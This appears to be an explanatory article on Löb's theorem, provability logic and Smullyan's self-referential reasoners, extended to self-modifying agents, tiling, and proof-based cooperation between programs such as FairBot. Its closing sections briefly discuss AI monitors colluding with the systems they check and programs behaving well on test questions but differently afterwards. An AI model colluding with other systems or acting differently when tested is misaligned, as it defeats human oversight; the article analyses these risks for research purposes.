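On the island, a self-fulfilling belief arises when a native tells the reasoner, "You will believe that I am a knight." If the reasoner comes to believe it, the native is a knight, and if not, he is a knave. A reflexive type 4 reasoner believes k ≡ Bk, and therefore Bk → k, so by Löb's theorem it believes k. This makes the native's statement true, so he is a knight. By the same reasoning, a native who says "You will never believe that I am a knave" is a knave, because the reasoner comes to believe that he is one, which makes his statement false.

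Georg Kreisel published the first answer to Henkin's question in 1953. He argued that the answer depends on which formula is used to express provability, because some formulas give a provable sentence and others a refutable one. Halbach and Visser, in *The Henkin Sentence*, explain this with simpler examples that Henkin suggested. One replaces "x is provable" with "x is provable and x is not s", where s is the sentence that results from applying this new formula to s. So s includes the claim that s is not s, and the system can refute it. But a consistent system can't also prove s, so the new formula still applies to exactly the provable sentences.

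Henkin objected that such a formula doesn't *express* provability, even if it picks out the right sentences. Löb didn't need to settle what "express" means. He listed conditions that any reasonable provability formula should meet, and proved that every formula meeting them makes Henkin's sentence provable. If the system is consistent, the altered formula must fail at least one of these conditions.

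Löb's first draft dealt only with Henkin's sentence. The journal's anonymous referee suggested the general theorem, along with a paradox that Löb added at the end of the paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox* (2017), the referee was Henkin.

### Curry's paradox

The paradox concerns sentences such as "If this sentence is true, then time is infinite." Call the sentence c. The argument about the native who promised to eat his hat works almost word for word, with "c is true" in place of "he is a knight". If we suppose that c is true, we can conclude that time is infinite. This proves that if c is true, time is infinite. That conditional is c itself, so c is true, and therefore time is infinite. The same argument would prove that all numbers are prime. Haskell Curry, an American logician, published an earlier form of the paradox in 1942.

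The argument is harmless on the island, because no native can make such a statement unless what he promises is true. But nothing similar prevents anyone from writing down c. Revising the logic of "not", as some people do in response to the liar paradox, doesn't help either, because the argument doesn't use the word.

Löb's proof differs from Curry's at step 5. From the supposition that he believes k, the reasoner can conclude only that he will *believe* C, and he needs the doctor's assurance to get from there to C. Curry's argument is about truth, and its corresponding step seems to need no such assurance, since if it is true that time is infinite, then time is infinite. If that step is available for every sentence, the argument can prove any sentence.

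Most logicians conclude that Löb's proof is sound and that Curry's argument relies on the faulty principle that "p is true" is equivalent to p for every sentence p. Graham Priest, writing in Inference (2021), finds this unsatisfying. On the usual view, some instances of the principle about truth are not true. But if a system proves only truths, every instance of Bp → p is true, although the system fails to prove some of them. Priest thinks we should expect to find an axiom system that proves them all, which would require giving up one of the logical rules in Löb's proof.

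His preferred candidate is the rule that takes us from p and p → q to q. Some systems of arithmetic without this rule prove every truth of ordinary arithmetic, including every instance of Bp → p. They also prove some contradictions, but they don't prove everything. In 2021 it was still unknown whether they prove Henkin's sentence, so Henkin's question remained open for these systems. This is a lot to give up, and Gödel's first theorem already gives a reason not to expect any consistent system of the usual kind to prove every arithmetical truth. Someone who accepts that has little reason to expect such a system to prove every instance of Bp → p.

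### Modest reasoners and type G

A reasoner is *modest* if it believes Bp → p only when it believes p, whereas a conceited reasoner believes Bp → p for every p. In these terms, Löb's theorem is that every reflexive type 4 reasoner is modest.

A reasoner believes itself modest if, for every p, it believes:

**B(Bp → p) → Bp**

In words: "If I ever believe that my believing p would make p true, then I will believe p." A *type G* reasoner is a type 4 reasoner who believes itself modest. *Forever Undecided* shows that four descriptions pick out the same reasoners:

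- type 4 and modest;
- type 4 and believes itself modest;
- type 3 and believes itself modest;
- type 4 and reflexive.

If a type 4 reasoner believes that it is modest, then it is modest. Suppose that it also believes Bp → p. Because it is normal, it believes B(Bp → p). Since it believes that it is modest, it then believes Bp, and from Bp and Bp → p it concludes p.

Conversely, a modest type 4 reasoner knows that it is modest. Let m be the proposition that the reasoner is modest about p. The reasoner can follow the argument in the last paragraph, so it believes Bm → m, or "If I believe m, then m is true." A modest reasoner believes Bm → m only if it believes m, so this reasoner believes m.

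A type G reasoner is reflexive even without a native's statement. For any given q, the proposition that reflexivity requires can be Bq → q. The reasoner believes that B(Bq → q) and Bq are equivalent, so it believes that Bq → q is equivalent to B(Bq → q) → q.

The third description is the surprising one, because a type 3 reasoner need not know that it is normal. Saul Kripke, Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently discovered that it will know this if it believes itself modest. Let r be the proposition "p is true and I believe p." The reasoner argues: "Suppose I come to believe p. Then I will believe that if I believe r, r is true, because believing r involves believing p. Since I am modest, I will therefore believe r, and so believe that I believe p." The reasoner thus believes Bp → BBp, which is all that a type 3 reasoner needs to be of type 4.

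Because of its modesty, a consistent type G reasoner can never believe, of any proposition p, that it doesn't believe p. For example, even if it never comes to believe that the moon is made of cheese, it can't believe that it never will. The reasoner knows that if it were inconsistent it would believe everything, so if it believed ¬Bp for any p, it would conclude that it is consistent. A type G reasoner that believes in its own consistency becomes inconsistent.

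### Provability logic

Logicians study type G under another name. If B means "it is provable that", the formulas that every type G reasoner believes become the theorems of a *modal logic*, which is propositional logic with an added symbol for a notion such as necessity or provability. Smullyan calls this logic G, and it now usually goes by GL, for Gödel and Löb. Its axioms are the tautologies and all formulas of two forms:

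- B(p → q) → (Bp → Bq)
- B(Bp → p) → Bp

It has two rules: from p and p → q, infer q; and from p, infer Bp. Kripke, de Jongh and Sambin showed that Bp → BBp does not have to be an axiom.

In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that GL proves a formula if and only if Peano arithmetic proves every translation of it into arithmetic. A translation replaces each letter with an arithmetical sentence and B with "Peano arithmetic proves". Sevilla Molina, in *Solovay's theorems of arithmetical adequacy for GL*, calls each choice of sentences a "realization". GL therefore contains every general law of provability that its notation can express and Peano arithmetic can prove.

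GL is also much easier to work with than arithmetic. Arbital's *Provability logic* notes that GL, unlike arithmetic, is decidable, meaning that a program can determine whether any given formula is a theorem. But a formula that GL does not prove may still have some provable translations. For example, GL does not prove Bp → p, but arithmetic proves it when p is "0 = 0".

In GL, if a sentence is equivalent to a formula about itself that mentions the sentence only inside B, then it is also equivalent to a sentence with no self-reference. There is essentially only one such sentence, as Encyclopedia.com's *Provability Logic* explains. "I am not provable" is equivalent to ¬B⊥, "this system is consistent", and "My negation is provable" is equivalent to B⊥, "this system is inconsistent". Henkin's "I am provable" is provable, so it is equivalent to any tautology.

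### Three reasoners who are all consistent

A consistent type G reasoner cannot believe that it is consistent. *Forever Undecided* compares it with two stranger reasoners who do have beliefs about their own consistency. A *type G\** reasoner believes everything that GL proves and also believes Bp → p for every p, so it is conceited. It draws all the conclusions of propositional logic but need not be normal. A *type Q* reasoner (for "queer") is a type G reasoner who believes that it is inconsistent.

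The *minimal* reasoner of each type believes only what every reasoner of that type has to believe. Smullyan proves that all three minimal reasoners are consistent:

| Minimal reasoner | What it believes about its own consistency | Is it consistent? | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type G | Nothing either way | Yes | Any answer to the question |
| Type G* | That it is consistent | Yes | Normality and accuracy |
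| Type Q | That it is inconsistent | Yes | Stability and accuracy |

The type Q reasoner believes B⊥ but never believes ⊥, so it is unstable. Its mistaken belief cannot lead it into a contradiction. If it could, the minimal type G reasoner could rule out B⊥ and so believe itself consistent, which is impossible by the second theorem.

The type G* reasoner rightly believes that it is consistent, but it can never believe that it believes this. Like every type G reasoner, it believes "I am consistent if and only if I don't believe that I am." Since it believes that it is consistent, it also believes, falsely, that it doesn't believe this. This makes it peculiar, like the conceited reasoner who met a native.

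The minimal type G* reasoner's beliefs would all be true if they were about the minimal type G reasoner instead of itself. When B means "the minimal type G reasoner believes", the minimal type G* reasoner believes exactly the true sentences built from B, → and ⊥. One of them is ¬B⊥, which means that the type G reasoner is consistent. The type G reasoner cannot believe this about itself.

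## Machines and artificial agents that reason about themselves

So far B has stood for what a reasoner believes or what a mathematical system proves. *Forever Undecided* adds another reading, in which BX means "the computer can print X". Smullyan imagines a computer that prints sentences, some of them about what it can and cannot print, and remarks that such computers interest people working in artificial intelligence. He then designs one, which also settles a worry he had raised, that the idea of a consistent, stable type G system might contain a subtle contradiction.

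### Fergusson's machine

Smullyan credits the machine to Malcolm Fergusson, a fictional logician from one of his earlier puzzle books. It prints expressions made from the ten digits and seven other symbols, which have these code numbers:

| Symbol | P | ⊥ | → | ( | ) | d | , |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The code number of a longer expression consists of the codes of its symbols written in a row. Pd, for example, has code number 16. The digits have longer codes (89 for the digit 1, 899 for 2, and so on) so that no two expressions share a number.

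P means "printable" and goes in front of a code number. Since ⊥ has code number 2, the sentence P2 means that the machine can print ⊥. The sentence P2 → ⊥ therefore means that it can't, or in other words that the machine is consistent.

The symbol d is short for *diagonalisation*, Gödel's device for constructing sentences that refer to themselves. Take any two expressions X and Y, with code numbers x and y. To diagonalise X with respect to Y, write X, then the two code numbers in brackets, then "→ Y":

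**X(x,y) → Y**

The sentence Pd(x,y) means that the machine can print this diagonalisation. Now let X be the expression Pd, with code number 16, and let Y be ⊥, with code number 2. The diagonalisation is:

**Pd(16,2) → ⊥**

The first half, Pd(16,2), means that the machine can print the diagonalisation of expression 16 with respect to expression 2. That diagonalisation is the whole sentence, so the sentence means "If the machine can print this sentence, then ⊥". It is therefore true exactly when the machine cannot print it.

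The sentence contains instructions for building itself rather than its own code number, which would be longer than the sentence. Replacing ⊥ with another sentence Y gives "If the machine can print this sentence, then Y", which is what the natives of Löb's Island say about belief.

### Why everything it prints is true

The machine can print four kinds of axiom at any time, and it has two rules for printing further sentences. In the table, BX is short for P followed by the code number of X.

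| What the machine may print | Why it is true |
|---|---|
| Any tautology | Tautologies are always true |
| B(X → Y) → (BX → BY) | A machine that can print X → Y and X can also print Y, by the first rule |
| BX → BBX | A machine that can print X can also print BX, by the second rule |
| Pd(x,y) ≡ B(X(x,y) → Y) | Both sides mean that the machine can print the diagonalisation |
| First rule: Y, after X and X → Y | Y is true if X and X → Y are |
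| Second rule: BX, after X | The machine has just printed X |

Suppose the machine printed something false, and consider the first false sentence on its list. It can't be an axiom, because all the axioms are true. It can't come from one of the rules either, because every sentence printed before it is true, and both rules derive only true sentences from true ones. So the machine never prints a false sentence.

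The machine never prints ⊥, because ⊥ is false, so it is consistent. It is also stable, because if it prints BX, then BX is true and it can print X. The first three kinds of axiom and the two rules make it type 4, and the fourth kind makes it reflexive, so it is of type G. By Gödel's second theorem, it can never print P2 → ⊥, the sentence that expresses its consistency, even though that sentence is true and has a one-paragraph proof. By the first theorem, it can print neither Pd(16,2) → ⊥ nor its negation.

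That paragraph relied on the notion of a true sentence, but the machine's language has a symbol for printability and none for truth. The proof is also easy because the machine is so limited. A few mathematicians have doubted the corresponding argument for Peano arithmetic, that its axioms are true and its rules preserve truth.

Inspector Craig, another of Smullyan's characters, has a machine that doesn't use code numbers. It has a symbol R, and the sentence XRY is true exactly when the machine can print (XRX) → Y. If X and Y are both ⊥, then ⊥R⊥ is true exactly when the machine can print (⊥R⊥) → ⊥. So (⊥R⊥) → ⊥ is true exactly when the machine can't print it. Smullyan shows that the machine can also prove ⊥R⊥ equivalent to B⊥, which makes (⊥R⊥) → ⊥ equivalent to "this machine is consistent".

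### An agent that builds its successor

Fergusson's machine only prints sentences. An agent that acts on what it proves has a practical use for Bp → p. Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant and opens a valve only after proving that this is safe. It could build a faster successor with the same axioms and the same rule. Before switching the successor on, it tries to prove that the successor will be safe too.

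Let s be the proposition that opening valve 7 is safe. The first agent can prove that if its successor opens the valve, then s is provable, that is, Bs. To conclude that opening it is safe, the first agent needs Bs → s. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only if it can prove s. It would have to find a safety proof for each thing its successor might do, so there would be little point in building a successor.

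In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the *Löbian obstacle*. They worked on *tiling* agents, whose properties repeat from one version to the next like tiles across a floor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses a more general definition, in which a set of properties tiles if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them. The paper also repeats a requirement from the 2013 work, the "Vingean principle", that an agent must be able to trust a successor without predicting what it will do.

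The agent could assume Bp → p for every p, but that would make it conceited. A conceited type 1 reasoner formed one false belief about itself after meeting a certain native. A conceited type 4 agent that can refer to its own proofs does much worse, because by Löb's theorem it proves every p, including both that opening valve 7 is safe and that it is dangerous.

### Ways around the obstacle

An agent can consistently assume Bp → p when B refers to a weaker system than its own. It can therefore trust a successor with fewer axioms, but each generation can then prove less than the one before. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to construct an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a level of strength chosen at the start.

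*Paradoxes of rational agency* favors limiting what the successor may do. If the successor only thinks and the first agent acts, the first agent needs to trust only the successor's judgement that an action is permissible, which is an easier problem. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean putting parts of its code off limits, so that it could improve its thinking but not everything else about itself.

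*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) limits the environment instead. Soares and Benja Fallenstein had shown that some proof-based agents can approve successors like themselves if they can prove certain facts about their environment. Soares shows that they can prove such facts when the environment is a causal graph (a diagram of what affects what) with a particular structure. Only an agent that already knows its environment has that structure can use the result.

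Another option is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about themselves. Smullyan's terms help explain why. The logics of knowledge S4 and S5 contain Bp → p for every p, so their agents are conceited. KD45, a common logic of belief, contains ¬B⊥, so its agents believe themselves consistent. *Löb-Safe Logics* proposes two replacements. Any replacement that keeps the self-referential sentences must drop either the agent's trust in itself or one of the conditions from which Löb's theorem follows.

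The most recent work on tiling mostly studies agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for such agents, though he did not show that they would tile. Demski and colleagues try to show this for agents that maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. Their agents follow *updateless decision theory*, which means they take the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in.

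One version of the theory chooses a complete policy, which specifies what to do in every possible situation. This version tiles if only outward behaviour is rewarded. Any policy that involves self-modification has the same outward behaviour as some policy that doesn't, so the two are equally good and the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because a single calculation settles everything in advance and there is no later agent to trust.

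The other version chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic but can go wrong. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, and has to choose again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing for one of each. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red on this one. To prove that this version tiles, Demski and colleagues first assume that no such traps arise, which they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". They then try narrower assumptions, but describe all their proofs as sketches and expect it to be a long time before such theorems yield much practical advice.

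Two papers treat the obstacle as a known limit and do not try to remove it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) mentions it alongside its own results on what self-improving programs cannot compute. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. This is reasonable for most engineering, but it gives up the certainty that made proof attractive.

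### Two programs that cooperate

In the tiling problem, Löb's theorem withholds an assurance that the agent wants. It is more helpful in the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with the first player's listed first:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
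|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

Now suppose each player submits a computer program, and each program can read the other's source code. A program could check whether the other is an exact copy of itself and cooperate only if it is. Two copies would then cooperate, and neither player would gain by submitting a different program. But the arrangement is fragile, since adding a comment to one of the programs would make both defect.

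*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a less restrictive program, FairBot, which cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots play each other, each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other's, and if neither finds a proof, both defect.

In fact they cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved. Let c be the proposition that the first program cooperates and d the proposition that the second does. Anyone who reads the source code can see that:

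**c ≡ Bd** and **d ≡ Bc**

Arithmetic can prove both formulas, and the rest follows in five steps:

1. From the two formulas, arithmetic proves Bd → c and Bc → d.
2. So it proves (Bc ∧ Bd) → (c ∧ d): if both propositions are provable, both programs cooperate.
3. It also proves B(c ∧ d) → (Bc ∧ Bd), because a proof of "c and d" yields a proof of each.
4. From steps 2 and 3, it proves B(c ∧ d) → (c ∧ d).
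5. By Löb's theorem, it proves c ∧ d.

Each program therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, so it cooperates too. The same thing happens on the island when two natives each tell a reflexive type 4 reasoner, "You will believe that the other one is a knight." The reasoner comes to believe, correctly, that both are knights.

Step 4 has the form Bp → p, which the agent in the chemical plant could not establish. Here the programs' own code supplies it, as the doctor's promise did for the sulphur baths. Unlike the doctor's promise, the code can't turn out to be wrong, because finding the proof makes the programs cooperate.

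If arithmetic proves only truths, no program can exploit FairBot, since FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. But it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it would gain more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues think this is a mistake, and compare it to someone with a cold infecting their friends to repay the virus for not making them sicker.

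They therefore propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against a program that always cooperates. The second proof needs a stronger system, arithmetic with the added axiom that arithmetic is consistent. This is because FairBot defects against the program that always defects only when arithmetic does not prove that the program will cooperate, and a consistent type G system can never prove that a sentence is unprovable in that same system.

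No program does best against every opponent, because for any program someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one. Barasz and colleagues also say that their results do not yet show that intelligent agents would cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. The programs must exchange source code with perfect reliability, and searching for the proofs might take impossibly long. They refer readers to books and papers by George Boolos and Per Lindström for the logic, and do not cite Smullyan.

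### Programs with limited time

FairBot as defined above is not quite a program, because it might search forever if no proof exists. Critch therefore limits its search to proofs of at most k characters, and it defects if it finds none. He reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two such FairBots would do against each other. Like Critch himself, they all at first wrongly expected both programs to search up to the limit and then defect.

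The ordinary form of Löb's theorem shows only that a proof exists, however long, so it doesn't settle what a reasoner can prove when the length of its proofs is limited. If p → q has a proof of *a* characters and p has one of *b* characters, then combining them proves q in about *a* + *b* characters, plus a fixed number of extra characters. A reasoner with a length limit may therefore be able to prove both premises but not the conclusion.

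Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem that takes the length of proofs into account. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Suppose the system proves, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. If f grows fast enough, the system also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. When p(k) is the statement "two FairBots with limit k cooperate", the theorem implies that they cooperate once k is large enough.

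The result also covers programs that are not copies of each other, even ones in different programming languages. Each program must cooperate if it finds a short enough proof that the other cooperates, and must allow longer proofs for opponents with longer code. So programs that always finish can cooperate by proof, but checking every possible text of up to k characters soon becomes impractical.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) formalise this theory in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They note that Berns (2026) had already formalised the version with no limit on proof length. They also solve an open problem about what happens when a FairBot with a proof-length limit, which defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, meets a program that cooperates unless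 it finds a proof that its opponent defects.

The solution uses symmetry. In the programs' proof system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns each program into the other, so their proof searches succeed or fail together. The programs must therefore take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and the other program cooperates.

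The same symmetry shows that trusting by default can backfire. Two programs that each cooperate unless they find a proof that the other defects will both defect, if the limit on their proof search is large enough. This is because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the proof that two FairBots cooperate gives a proof that these two programs defect, which each of them finds.

### How far this applies to language models

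These agents have little in common with the language models of 2026. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) had already objected that AI owed its recent success to a move from logic to statistical learning, and that an agent's proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical calculations because they depend on assumed probabilities. The theorems still hold, but the objection limits where they apply. An agent that never requires a proof before acting will not run into the Löbian obstacle, but it will also have no proof of safety.

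Cooperation by proof also requires players to be able to read each other's programs. Duclaux and colleagues point out that someone dealing with a deployed model may be able to ask it questions but not inspect its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They prove that if each player can always change what its program does without the other noticing, the only stable outcomes in which players don't randomise are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both defect. Asking questions in advance doesn't solve the problem, because a program could behave well on the test questions and differently afterwards. In their experiments with partial information, programs cooperated more when they could learn more about each other.

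Duclaux and colleagues worry about the cooperation that Barasz and colleagues hoped for. Some methods for keeping AI systems safe use one system to check another, and these methods fail if the two collude. Such systems may be safer if neither can learn much about the other.

Language models can also take part by writing programs that play for them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, chose this arrangement because people can inspect and test a short program, whereas a model's weights are opaque. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled.

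Models then wrote programs to play each other and revised them over ten rounds. Before each round, a model could read its opponent's previous program. Models instructed to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. The programs analysed each other's code but did not look for proofs about it, so the cooperation that emerged did not depend on Löb's theorem.
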